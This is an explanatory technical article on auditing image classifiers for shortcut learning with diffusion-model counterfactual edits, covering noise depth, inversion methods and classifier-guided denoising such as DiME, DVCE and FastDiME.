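# Diffusion-model counterfactual editing for auditing image classifiers

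## What a counterfactual edit asks of an image classifier

Counterfactual image editing is a way to find out which visual cues an image classifier relies on. An auditor slightly changes a real photograph with a generative model, then compares the audited classifier's predictions before and after the change. The altered photograph, called a counterfactual edit, shows how the scene would have looked if something in it had been different. Since 2022, researchers have made these edits with diffusion models, which are neural networks that produce images by removing noise in many small steps.

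Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to recognise heart disease on chest X-rays. Many of the patients with heart disease have a pacemaker, which appears on the image as a sharp-edged metal box with wires. The classifier could learn to find pacemakers and learn very little about hearts. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, raised this possibility and trained a network to detect pacemakers. It reached an AUROC of 0.97. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.)

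A diagnostic classifier does not necessarily use every cue that can be detected. Jabbour and colleagues also trained heart-failure classifiers on data deliberately skewed so that a patient's diagnosis exactly matched an unrelated attribute. Skewing the data by sex lowered the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.66 on test patients for whom the link did not hold. Skewing it by pacemaker did not visibly lower the AUROC, though only 9% of the patients had one and the error bars were wide. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, later planted the pacemaker cue in another dataset and obtained a classifier that depended on it. Classifiers can therefore learn to depend on such cues, but an auditor has to check each classifier separately.

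### Shortcuts, and why accuracy and heat maps miss them

A classifier that uses a pacemaker as a sign of heart disease is relying on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy dataset of stars and moons to explain why ordinary testing overlooks shortcuts. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could tell them apart by shape, by location or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The test images followed the same pattern, so all three rules worked equally well on them. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes.

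Real classifiers are in the same position, because developers usually test them on a held-back part of their own data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that this part often contains the same misleading correlations, so accuracy overstates how well the classifier will do elsewhere. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanners, imaging protocols, hospital routines and the mix of patients as possible sources of these correlations in medicine.

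An auditor who already suspects a cue can split the test set by it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) did this for collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with a chest drain. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.85 when the positive images contained drains and 0.77 when they did not. The gap is strong grounds for suspecting a shortcut that nobody had planted, but patients with drains may differ from other patients in ways unrelated to the drain. For this reason, Weng and colleagues object that split test sets cannot confirm shortcut learning. Ideally, an auditor would compare images of the same patient with and without the drain.

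The usual alternative is a heat map, which colours each pixel by how much it contributes to the prediction. It shows which location matters, but not which property at that location. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) compares a classifier for "pointy nose" with one for "big nose", and the heat maps for both highlight the nose. *Explaining in Style* (2021) points out that size and colour are hard to show on a heat map because they have no location of their own, and that a map of the important areas doesn't show how they would have to change. The pacemaker's wires end inside the heart, so a bright patch over the heart could come from the wires or from the heart's size.

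Heat maps do worst with shortcuts that nobody suspects, which is where an auditor most needs them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to depend on a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background, then tested heat maps and two other kinds of explanation. In a study with 200 participants, none of the methods helped people who did not know what to look for. Heat maps also raised false alarms about classifiers that did not use the planted cue.

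### Two questions about one X-ray

Auditors can use an edit to answer two different questions. For example, a classifier might give a 90% probability of heart disease for an X-ray of a patient with an enlarged heart and a pacemaker.

With a target-class edit, the auditor asks what would have to change for the prediction to flip. The auditor chooses a target class, here "no heart disease", and an algorithm searches for a small, realistic change that makes the classifier assign it, without being told what to alter. If the heart shrinks and the pacemaker stays, the prediction depends on heart size. If the pacemaker disappears and the heart stays the same, that is evidence of a shortcut. Both may well change, in which case the edit doesn't show how much each contributed.

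In an attribute edit, the auditor chooses a property and tests whether editing it changes the prediction. Here the edit removes the pacemaker and leaves the heart unchanged. The patient is still just as ill, so the true label is the same and a sound classifier's prediction should stay near 90%. A fall to 40% would mean the prediction depended heavily on the pacemaker.

A target-class edit can show that a classifier uses an attribute, but it can't show that the classifier doesn't use one. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which introduced this kind of explanation for automated decisions, gives race as an example. If the edit that flips a decision changes a person's race, the decision depended on race, but an edit that leaves race alone does not show that race was irrelevant. Several different edits may change the prediction, and the algorithm returns only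 one. So if an edit flips the prediction for an X-ray by making the heart smaller, the classifier may still be using pacemakers. An attribute edit tests the pacemaker directly, but only if the auditor has thought of pacemakers. It seems sensible to use target-class edits to find attributes the classifier might be using, and attribute edits to test them.

### What the edit must satisfy

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, set three requirements for a target-class edit. The audited classifier must assign the edited image to the target class with high probability, the image must look natural, and it must stay close to the original, changing only the content that the new class requires. An attribute edit must also look natural and stay close to the original, but the first requirement is replaced by one that the edit change the named property.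 The test then measures how much the prediction changes as a result.

Most methods for target-class edits start from some version of this objective:

minimise over x′:  L(f(x′), c) + λ · d(x, x′)

Here x is the original image, x′ the edited one, f the audited classifier and c the target class. The classification loss L is large when f assigns x′ a low probability of c. The distance d measures how much x′ differs from x, for example by summing the absolute differences between their pixels, and λ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. Raising λ keeps the edits smaller, but they may then fail to flip the prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* makes the same trade-off by weighting the classification term instead and raising that weight until the prediction is close enough to the target.

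The objective has terms for the prediction and closeness but none for realism, so it does not work for images.

### Why changing pixels directly fails

Neural networks are differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss and adjust all the pixels accordingly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, before anyone proposed it as a form of explanation. They minimised a weighted size of the change plus the classifier's loss for a chosen wrong label, which is the objective above in different notation. The search succeeded for every network and image they tried. In one set of examples, the network labelled all the altered photographs "ostrich", although a person could hardly tell them from the originals. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of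 the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Adversarial examples are images whose prediction changes because of a perturbation that shows a person nothing meaningful. One common explanation, which *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reviews, is that networks respond almost linearly to small changes and that images have many pixels. In an invented but plausible example, each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 greyscale image moves by 0.0065 in whichever direction raises the target score, and each unit of change in a pixel adds 0.01 points on average. The score then rises by about 3.3 points, which is often enough to flip a prediction, even though no single pixel has changed noticeably.

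Such an image satisfies the objective extremely well because it flips the prediction while barely differing from the original. An adversarial perturbation is, in the 2017 paper's phrase, "a counterfactual by a different name", but it lies slightly outside the space of real images and so doesn't describe a possible world. It proves that the classifier is fragile, but the auditor learns nothing from it about pacemakers. The search has to stay among images that could have been photographs, which requires a model of what photographs look like.

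### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. To train one, a programmer first needs a way to spoil images by a known amount. Write x_0 for the clean image and x_t for the same image after t steps of noising. There is a formula that jumps to any step directly:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · e

The noise e is a random number for each pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. As t grows, a_t falls from near 1 towards 0, so noise gradually replaces the picture until practically only noise remains at the last step.

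If a pixel has x_0 = 0.5 and the random draw gives e = 1 at a step where a_t = 0.64, the noisy value is √0.64 × 0.5 + √(1 − 0.64) × 1 = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0.

To train the network, the programmer picks an image, a step t and some noise, computes x_t, and gives the network x_t and t. The network predicts the noise, and training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and the noise that was added. To predict well, the network has to separate the picture from the noise, so it learns a good deal about how pictures look.

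The formula can be solved for the clean image, so a prediction of the noise also gives a prediction of the clean image. If the network predicts e = 1 for the pixel above, the estimated clean value is (1.0 − 0.6 × 1) / 0.8 = 0.5, which is correct. If it predicts 0.9, the estimate is 0.575. This one-step prediction of the clean image is called the denoised estimate.

The model removes only a little noise at a time because many different clean images could lie behind a very noisy one, and the denoised estimate from a single step is roughly their average, which looks blurred. If the current step had added noise with a variance of 0.02, the standard update would move the pixel from 1.0 to about 0.976 and add a small amount of fresh noise, and the result would go back into the network. To create a new image, the model starts from pure noise and runs through all the steps. The fresh noise makes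 each run different. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) count this as an advantage in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, since one X-ray may have several informative edits.

DiME was the first method to use diffusion for counterfactual explanations. It partially noises the photograph, then uses the audited classifier to steer each denoising step, a technique called guidance. The diffusion model helps keep the edited image realistic, but the result can still be adversarial. Augustin and colleagues found that guidance from an ordinary classifier could leave the image almost unchanged.

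### Latent diffusion and text prompts

Running a large network hundreds of times on every pixel takes a lot of computation, so latent diffusion works on a compressed version of the image. One network, the encoder, learns to turn an image into a smaller array of numbers called the latent, and another, the decoder, learns to turn the latent back into an image. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used latent diffusion model, a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels takes up 786,432 numbers and its latent takes up 16,384, a 48th as many. Noising and denoising work exactly as above, but on latent values instead of pixels, and the decoder produces the picture at the end. The drawback for an audit is that compression loses fine detail, so a photograph that passes through the encoder and decoder comes back slightly different even if nobody edits it.

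Stable Diffusion also accepts a text prompt. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, which the noise predictor receives as an extra input at every step. The predictor was trained on captioned images, so its noise estimate depends on the prompt. With the prompt "chest X-ray with a pacemaker", it treats whatever does not fit that description as noise, and a pacemaker appears over many steps.

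Prompts often act too weakly by themselves, and classifier-free guidance strengthens them. During training the programmer leaves out the caption for a small share of the images, so that one network learns to guess the noise with and without a prompt. During generation it makes both guesses at each step, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

guess used = guess without prompt + w · (guess with prompt − guess without prompt)

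For the pixel above, suppose the guesses are 0.9 without the prompt and 1.0 with it. At w = 1 the formula returns the prompted guess, and the denoised estimate is 0.5. At w = 3 it returns 1.2, and the estimate drops to 0.35. A higher w makes the image match the prompt more closely but usually changes the image more.

Classifier-free guidance needs no classifier, which matters for an audit. In DiME, the diffusion model has no information about the classes, and the audited classifier steers the edit towards "no heart disease". When a prompt alone steers the edit, the meaning of "pacemaker" comes from the generator's training captions, and the auditor uses the audited classifier only afterwards, to compare its predictions. This suits attribute edits, provided that the generator changes only what the prompt names.

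An edit can change more than the feature it targets. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) edited real chest X-rays with a version of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had adapted to such images, using prompts that each named one finding. Two radiology readers, who did not know the prompts, judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 35 to 50% of the images for most other findings, and in 92% of the images for fluid in the lungs, where doctors would expect one. If an auditor adds a lung mass to test a heart-disease classifier and the edit also enlarges the heart, the classifier may be correct to predict a higher chance of heart disease.

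## Adding noise to a photograph and recovering it

Some of an edit's unintended changes arise before a prompt or classifier steers it. A diffusion model can only denoise, so an auditor must first turn the photograph into a noisy image. The simplest way is to add random noise. The alternative, inversion, is to find the particular noise from which the model regenerates that photograph.

### Noise depth

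Starting from pure noise would give an image unrelated to the patient's X-ray, so editing methods noise the photograph only partway, to a point called the noise depth. The noising formula weights the image by √a_t and the noise by √(1 − a_t). Suppose a feature is 0.5 brighter than its surroundings, with pixel values running from −1 to 1. The last two columns below show that difference divided by the typical size of the noise, for a feature one pixel wide and for one that fills a block of 16 by 16 pixels.

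| a_t | Weight of image | Weight of noise | One pixel | 16 × 16 block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.5 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 2.7 |

The block does better because averaging over its 256 pixels reduces the noise 16-fold without changing the difference in brightness. At a_t = 0.5 the network can still recover the outline of the heart, but it has to redraw the fine texture using what was typical of its training images. At 0.1 little more than large shapes remain. Greater depth therefore allows larger changes but makes the result less like the original.

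Jeanneret and colleagues measured this trade-off for DiME on photographs of celebrities' faces. When edits started from step 50, 60 or 70 of 200, the flip rate (the share of edited images that the classifier assigns to the target class) was 92.4%, 97.9% and 99.7%, respectively. Among successful edits, the average pixel difference from the original rose from 0.0406 to 0.0430 and then 0.0479. They chose step 60. Augustin and colleagues start their method, DVCE, from step 100 of 200, because a distance penalty alone did not keep the edits close to the original. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) builds its method, ACE, around adversarial perturbations. ACE uses only 5 steps of 50 on the same kind of faces.

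These step counts are not directly comparable, because the amount of noise at a given step depends on the schedule, the list of a_t values that the model uses. Two common schedules are linear and cosine. At 10%, 30% and 50% of the way through, a_t is about 0.90, 0.40 and 0.08 on the linear schedule, and about 0.97, 0.79 and 0.49 on the cosine schedule. Halfway through, the photograph is therefore almost obliterated on the linear schedule but still about half signal on the cosine schedule.

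The number of steps also depends partly on speed, since a programmer can make a trained model skip some of them. DiME's model was trained with 500 steps and runs with 200. ACE uses the same model for these faces but runs it with 50, so the two fractions are comparable here. DiME goes 30% of the way and ACE goes 10%. For other datasets, ACE still uses 5 steps, but out of 25 or 100, which is 20% or 5% of the way. The value of a_t at the starting point would be a more useful number to publish.

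### What the round trip changes by itself

As a check on DiME, Jeanneret and colleagues noised the faces to the usual depth and denoised them without guidance. The classifier changed its prediction for 8.6% of them. These images differed from their originals by an average of 0.0492 per pixel, compared with 0.0430 for full DiME edits, which include a penalty for moving away from the original. The two averages cover different images, so the comparison is loose, but noising and denoising alone evidently change pixels about as much as a full edit does.

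Guidance does not prevent this kind of damage. DiME's edits targeted smiles and age but also slightly changed the shapes of pendants and hands. ACE adds less noise, but its denoising still altered people's hair.

An auditor therefore needs a control, which is the same photograph noised and denoised in the same way but without the edit. Suppose the heart-disease classifier gives 90% for the original X-ray, 82% for the unedited reconstruction and 40% after an edit that removes the pacemaker. Of the 50-point fall between the original and the edited image, 8 points appeared without any edit, so comparing only those two images would overstate the effect of removing the pacemaker. It makes sense to repeat the test with several random draws of noise, using the same draws for the edit and its control.

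The background rate matters more when the measured effect is small. A background rate of 8.6% hardly affects the interpretation of DiME's 97.9%, but if an attribute edit flipped 10% of predictions, most of those flips could come from the round trip.

### Inversion and its errors

Random noising offers no guarantee that the model will return to the photograph it started from, as *MDP* (2023) points out. Inversion tries to provide one, and it starts from a sampling method called DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), which adds no fresh noise. At each step, DDIM splits the noisy image into the denoised estimate and the predicted noise, then recombines them in the proportions of the next, cleaner level:

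x_{t−1} = √a_{t−1} · (denoised estimate) + √(1 − a_{t−1}) · e(x_t)

Here e(x_t) is the noise the network predicts for x_t. In the earlier example, the pixel had a noisy value of 1.0, a predicted noise of 1 and a denoised estimate of 0.5, with a_t = 0.64. If a_{t−1} is 0.81, the next value is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.436 × 1 = 0.886. The update has no random term, so the same starting noise always gives the same image.

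DDIM inversion runs these steps in reverse, from the photograph towards noise. Undoing a step requires e(x_t), but x_t is not yet known. The algorithm uses e(x_{t−1}) instead, assuming that the prediction hardly changes between neighbouring steps. If the network predicts 0.95 for the value 0.886, the inversion arrives at 0.989 instead of 1.0.

Such errors stay small without text guidance, but classifier-free guidance multiplies any error in the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions. If the discrepancy of 0.05 lies in that difference, a guidance weight of 7.5 (Stable Diffusion's default) increases it to 0.375. The inversion then arrives at 0.920, and the next step starts from this wrong value.

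*EDICT* (Wallace, Gokul and Naik, 2022) measured reconstruction error on 5,000 captioned photographs. Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder alone gave a mean squared error of 0.015, the lowest any inversion can reach. DDIM inversion over 50 steps gave 0.030 without text and 0.420 with full guidance. Increasing the number of steps to 200 lowered the error without text to 0.023 but raised the error with full guidance to 0.497, so smaller steps do not fix inversion under full guidance.

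An auditor could simply turn the guidance down, but then the prompt may be too weak to make the edit. Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, found a way to keep it high. Their algorithm first inverts the photograph with a guidance weight of 1, which amplifies nothing, and stores the latent at every step. Call these stored latents z*_t. It then denoises with a weight of 7.5 and corrects the course as it goes. At each step it minimises

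‖ z*_{t−1} − z_{t−1}(z̄_t, ∅_t, C) ‖²

where z̄_t is the latent that the corrected run has reached, C represents the prompt, and z_{t−1}(…) is the latent that one guided step produces. The only thing the algorithm adjusts is ∅_t, the "null text", a set of vectors that normally represents an empty prompt. At a guidance weight of 7.5 the prediction without the prompt enters the formula with a weight of −6.5, so small adjustments to ∅_t have a large effect. The network and the prompt stay as they were, which is why the auditor can afterwards edit the image by changing words.

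Good reconstructions took about a minute per image on one A100 graphics card. Mokady and colleagues compared their edits with those of SDEdit, which adds random noise to the image up to an intermediate level and then denoises it with the new prompt. In a test of 1,000 edits that replaced the main object with another, a classifier recognised the new object in 61.1% of their images and 36.5% of SDEdit's.

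*Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) removes the optimisation by using the original prompt as the null text. The predictions with and without the prompt are then identical during reconstruction, so guidance, which multiplies the difference between them, has no effect. A later version, *Negative Prompt Inversion* (2025), reports a speedup of more than 30-fold, with reconstructions that look equally good.

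EDICT makes each step exactly reversible. It keeps two copies of the latent, x and y, which start out equal, and updates each with the noise that the network predicts for the other:

x_{t−1} = A · x_t + B · e(y_t)

y_{t−1} = A · y_t + B · e(x_{t−1})

The schedule determines the constants A and B. To reverse the step, the algorithm passes the known x_{t−1} through the network, which gives exactly the noise used in the second line, and solves for y_t. It then uses y_t to get the noise used in the first line and solves for x_t. The reversal is exact except for rounding error.

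The two copies tend to drift apart, so EDICT also mixes them after every step, keeping about 93% of each and taking the rest from the other. The mixing is also reversible, but heavier mixing would magnify rounding errors when the process is reversed. Wallace and colleagues reached the floor of 0.015 even with full guidance, using twice the computation. *Rex* (2025), which develops other reversible methods, argues that EDICT's error per step shrinks only in proportion to the step size. Halving the step size halves each error but doubles the number of steps, so the total error may not fall. This criticism applies to how accurately EDICT follows the model's ideal path from noise to image, not to the reversal, which remains exact.

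Audits have used both techniques. LANCE, which edits attributes named in words, relies on null-text inversion, and TIME, which edits images toward a target class with a text-to-image model, relies on EDICT. Exact reconstruction guarantees only that the original image is recovered when the prompt is unchanged. When the auditor changes a word, the diffusion network's predictions also change, and these changes can occur anywhere in the image.

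### Holding the layout with attention maps

Prompt-to-prompt editing limits these changes by reusing part of the original computation. In Stable Diffusion, a mechanism called cross-attention gives each location in the image a weight for each word of the prompt. The weights for one word form an attention map, which shows roughly where in the image that word takes effect.

*Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) starts from the observation that these maps largely fix the layout. The method runs the model once with the original prompt and once with the edited one, and copies the maps from the first run into the second. If the prompt describes a baby lying on a sofa and the auditor replaces "baby" with "robot", the robot appears where the baby was because the new word receives the old word's map. *Attention in Diffusion Model* (2025) describes two other operations.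 A user can add a phrase, and the original words keep their maps while the new ones get their own. A user can also scale one word's map to strengthen or weaken that word's effect.

The user also chooses what share of the steps in the second run reuse the maps. Reuse matters most in the early steps, when the layout emerges. *Can Pre-Trained Text-to-Image Models Generate Visual Goals for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) reused them for the first 40 of 50 steps. A larger share holds shapes and positions more firmly, but it can also block an edit that needs a new shape, such as turning an enlarged heart into a normal one. A smaller share gives the new prompt more influence but lets other objects shift. In either case, colours and textures can still change, because the maps control where a word acts, not what it looks like there.

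For a real photograph, this method first needs inversion and a caption of the original. Mokady and colleagues found that the caption should mention whatever the user wants to edit, because otherwise the method has no suitable map to reuse. To test whether a classifier relies on the background, an auditor would need to start with a caption that describes the background.

### Inversion for current models

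Newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use rectified flow, which mixes image and noise linearly. In the notation of *Wavelet-Guided Semantic Signal Compensation for Inversion-Free Image Editing* (2026), the mixture is x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · x_1, where x_0 is the clean image, x_1 is pure noise, and t runs from 0 to 1. Noise depth is easier to read from t than from a_t in the older formula, since t = 0.3 means 70% image and 30% noise, the same ratio as a_t ≈ 0.84. The network predicts a velocity, the direction in which the mixture should move, and the sampler follows it in small steps.

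Inverting such a model is again difficult because the algorithm needs the velocity at a point it has not yet reached, and the errors are larger than with DDIM. *DirectEdit* (2026) tested plain inversion with FLUX on a benchmark of 700 images and found a squared error about 75 times that from encoding and decoding the images without inversion.

DirectEdit corrects this error by storing the difference between the latent before and after each inversion step. During reconstruction, the algorithm adds that difference to the current latent before passing it to the network. The network then receives the same input as during inversion and returns the same velocity, so each step exactly reverses the corresponding inversion step. This reduces the reconstruction error to that of the encoder and decoder, with no extra runs of the network.

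Other methods avoid inversion. FlowEdit mixes the photograph with random noise at each step, computes the velocity for the original prompt and for the edited one, and moves the image by the difference. If both prompts and both guidance weights are the same, the difference is zero and the photograph is always unchanged, so an unedited reconstruction is useless as a control. The auditor could instead use a neutral edit, such as replacing a word with a synonym. A third group of methods trains on before-and-after image pairs with written instructions. *DirectEdit* warns that such training is resource-intensive and can introduce biases from the pairs, which would be a serious problem if the pairs linked the attribute under test with other changes.

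No single method has replaced the older ones. *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) still adapts null-text inversion, while *SlerpFlow* (2026) proposes another correction for rectified flow. Newer generators do not always preserve more of the photograph. In *DirectEdit*'s comparison, prompt-to-prompt editing with the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a background error of 34 (mean squared error, in units of 0.0001). Six methods that used FLUX without a mask to protect the background had errors from 48 to 120, though their edits matched the new prompt better. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer method called DNAEdit did better than prompt-to-prompt on both measures, with a background error of 26.

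## Steering the denoising with the classifier's gradient

Noising and denoising a photograph changes it in no particular direction. To flip a prediction, methods such as DiME add a term computed from the audited classifier to every denoising step.

### The guided step

An ordinary denoising step computes a mean from the noisy image x_t and adds a little fresh noise. A guided step first shifts the mean:

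new mean = μ(x_t) − s · ∇L

Here μ(x_t) is the ordinary mean, s is the variance of the fresh noise, and L is a loss that falls as the image gets closer to what the auditor wants. The gradient ∇L gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter, so subtracting it lowers the loss.

If the pixel from the earlier example has a noisy value of 1.0, with a_t = 0.64 and s = 0.02, and the network predicts a noise of 0.9, the ordinary mean is about 0.980. A gradient of −0.5 at this pixel means that brightening it would lower the loss, so the guided mean rises to 0.980 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.990. This shift is tiny, but guidance is applied to every pixel at every step, and each step starts from the result of the last.

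The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Ideally, the sampler would choose the next image with probability proportional to the product of two factors: how likely the image is under the diffusion model, and how likely the target class is given the image. The first factor is a normal distribution around μ(x_t). If the logarithm of the second factor is roughly linear near μ(x_t), the product is a normal distribution with the same variance and the shifted mean above. Augustin and colleagues caution that this requires a loss with low curvature, which is hard to verify once the loss combines a classifier with distance and other terms.

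Computing the gradient requires access to the classifier's weights, so an auditor who can only submit images and see the predictions cannot use this guidance. The diffusion model must also be trained on images similar to those used in the audit, but the training images don't need labels.

### Why noise is an obstacle

The intermediate images are noisy, but the audited classifier was trained on clean ones. In *GradCheck* (2024), one such classifier was right on 99.2% of clean images but only 26.65% of images with diffusion noise. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested a classifier that recognises women in celebrity photographs. Its accuracy fell to random guessing less than a quarter of the way through the noising steps, although most of the picture still remains at the quarter mark (a_t is about 0.77 on the paper's schedule).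 DVCE starts from a noisier image than the one at the quarter mark, on either of the common schedules.

The gradients also become unreliable. Vaeth and colleagues added the same noise to a photograph at two neighbouring levels and compared the classifier's gradients. The gradients differed far more between the two levels than they did for a classifier trained on noisy images, so successive guidance steps could easily work against each other.

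The original form of guidance uses a classifier trained on noisy images. In *GradCheck*, training on noise raised accuracy on noisy images to 64.1% and kept it above 99% on clean ones. But retraining defeats the purpose of an audit, because it produces a different classifier. Noise hides fine texture and leaves large shapes, so the retrained classifier might well rely on different cues from the classifier the hospital uses.

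### DiME's full clean images

Jeanneret and colleagues solve the problem by generating a clean image at every step. DiME works as follows:

1. Noise the photograph to step 60.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current clean image, which at first is the photograph itself, and multiply it by 1/√a_t.
3. Use the result to take one guided step, which gives a slightly less noisy image.
4. Denoise that image all the way without guidance to get a new clean image.
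5. Repeat from 2 until no noise remains.

The loss has three parts. The main part is the negative of the classifier's logit for the target class. The second is a perceptual distance between the original and edited images, computed from the features of another pretrained network. The third is a small penalty on pixel differences.

If the prediction has not flipped, DiME starts again with a larger weight on the classifier, trying 8, 10 and then 15. When each weight was used alone, they flipped 80.1%, 88.0% and 97.7% of the predictions respectively. Larger weights also changed the faces more and made them less realistic. Jeanneret and colleagues warn that too large a weight adds noise that the diffusion model cannot recognise and turns into artefacts, which may by chance affect the classifier.

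Using the factor 1/√a_t in the second step, instead of exact backpropagation, saves a great deal of memory. The loss depends on the clean image, but the push must act on the noisy one. Backpropagation would trace how every noisy pixel affects every clean pixel through up to 60 denoising calls, and the computer would have to store the intermediate results of every call.

DiME instead solves the noising formula for the clean image:

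clean image = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · e) / √a_t

If the noise e stays fixed, raising a noisy pixel by some amount raises the corresponding clean pixel by 1/√a_t times that amount. At a_t = 0.64 the factor is 1.25, so a gradient of −0.4 at the clean pixel becomes −0.5 at the noisy one, the value in the guided step above. Keeping e fixed is an approximation, because changing one noisy pixel changes the network's noise prediction at that pixel and at others, and DiME leaves out these effects.

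DiME needs a lot of computation because it runs the diffusion model forwards many times. An edit that starts at step 60 needs about 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 network calls, close to the roughly 1,800 that Jeanneret and colleagues report. Weng and colleagues are mistaken when they remark in passing that DiME backpropagates through the whole diffusion process.

The gradient should be an average over several possible clean images, but DiME generates only one per step. Jeanneret and colleagues argue that the resulting errors average out over the steps. The target probability fluctuated early in the process and settled around step 20, when little noise remained. Five runs with different random draws had flip rates between 97.6% and 98.2%, although the faces differed visibly.

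### Where to take the gradient

Jeanneret and colleagues compared DiME with simpler versions on a small random set of faces to test whether the clean images were necessary. The last two columns cover successful edits only.

| Gradient taken at | Flip rate | Average pixel difference | Average target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 8.6% | 0.0492 | 74% |
| The noisy image | 19.7% | 0.0454 | 70% |
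| The original photograph | 70.0% | 0.0624 | 86% |
| New clean images, until the first flip | 97.3% | 0.0467 | 65% |
| New clean images, at every step | 97.9% | 0.0430 | 92% |

Guidance with gradients computed at the noisy image flipped only 11 percentage points more predictions than no guidance, which is consistent with classifiers trained on clean images failing on noisy ones. The gradient at the original photograph avoids the noise problem, but it does not reflect what the edit has already changed. It keeps pushing the same pixels in the same direction, and guidance with this gradient changed the images most.

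Stopping DiME as soon as the classifier's prediction flipped did not make the edits smaller. Jeanneret and colleagues attributed the poorer results of early stopping to ending the optimisation too soon. An auditor therefore cannot get the smallest sufficient edit from DiME just by stopping it early.

### Using the denoised estimate

The denoised estimate provides a clean image with less computation, since it takes one network call. For the pixel above, whose predicted noise is 0.9, the estimate is 0.575. DVCE and FastDiME (Weng et al.) both classify the image made up of these estimates, but they differ in how they carry the gradient back to the noisy image.

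DVCE backpropagates through the single network call. Suppose raising the noisy pixel from 1.0 to 1.1 raises the predicted noise from 0.9 to 1.0. The estimate then rises from 0.575 to 0.625, half as much as the noisy pixel. A gradient of −0.4 at the estimate therefore becomes −0.2 at the noisy pixel, whereas DiME's factor of 1.25 would give −0.5. Backpropagation accounts for the network's response, but it requires storing the intermediate results of the call.

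FastDiME skips this step and uses the gradient at the estimate in place of the gradient at the noisy image. Weng and colleagues justify this by noting that the two images converge as denoising proceeds. They also tested GMD, which backpropagates through the network as DVCE does. With similar masks, which confine an edit to part of the image, GMD flipped 88.1% of smile predictions and FastDiME flipped 99.7%. They attribute the gap to noisy gradients in GMD, but tuning may have contributed, since backpropagation changes the size of a gradient as well as its direction.

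The denoised estimate does not remove the noise problem entirely. Vaeth and colleagues found that it restored high accuracy and made the gradients much more stable, but less stable than those of a noise-trained classifier. Their remedy is a moving average:

push used = 0.99 · previous push + 0.01 · new gradient

This made the gradients about as stable as the noise-trained classifier's, especially in the less noisy half of the process. The method is attractive for an audit because every gradient still comes from the audited classifier. However, Vaeth and colleagues generated new images from pure noise. The average starts at zero and would reach only 45% of full strength after 60 steps with a constant gradient, so an edit that starts at step 60 would need a larger guidance weight.

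### The gradient at an average image

The denoised estimate is roughly an average of the possible clean images, so the classifier's gradient at the estimate can differ from the average of its gradients at those images. Suppose a pixel lies where there may or may not be a pacemaker, and its clean value is equally likely to be 0.2 (tissue) or 0.95 (metal). The estimate is then about 0.575, which corresponds to a half-transparent pacemaker that no real X-ray contains. If the classifier's score rises steeply between 0.5 and 0.65 and is flat elsewhere, the gradient is zero at both possible values, so the average gradient is zero, but the gradient at 0.575 is large.

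Neither gradient is exactly right here. Brightening the noisy pixel also makes the metal more likely, which can change the prediction even though the score is flat at both values. DVCE's backpropagation includes this effect, at least for the average image, but the shortcuts in DiME and FastDiME omit it.

The same problem affects the loss itself, where *Guidance with Spherical Gaussian Constraint for Conditional Diffusion* (2024) calls the difference the Jensen gap. *One step further with Monte-Carlo sampler to guide diffusion better* (2026) proves a limit on it for smooth functions:

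loss at the average image − average loss ≤ (K / 2) · total variance

The total variance measures how widely the possible clean images differ, and K limits how quickly the gradient can change. The gap matters most for classifiers that react sharply to small changes, and at the start of an edit, when heavy noise leaves many clean images plausible. It disappears towards the end, when only one plausible clean image remains.

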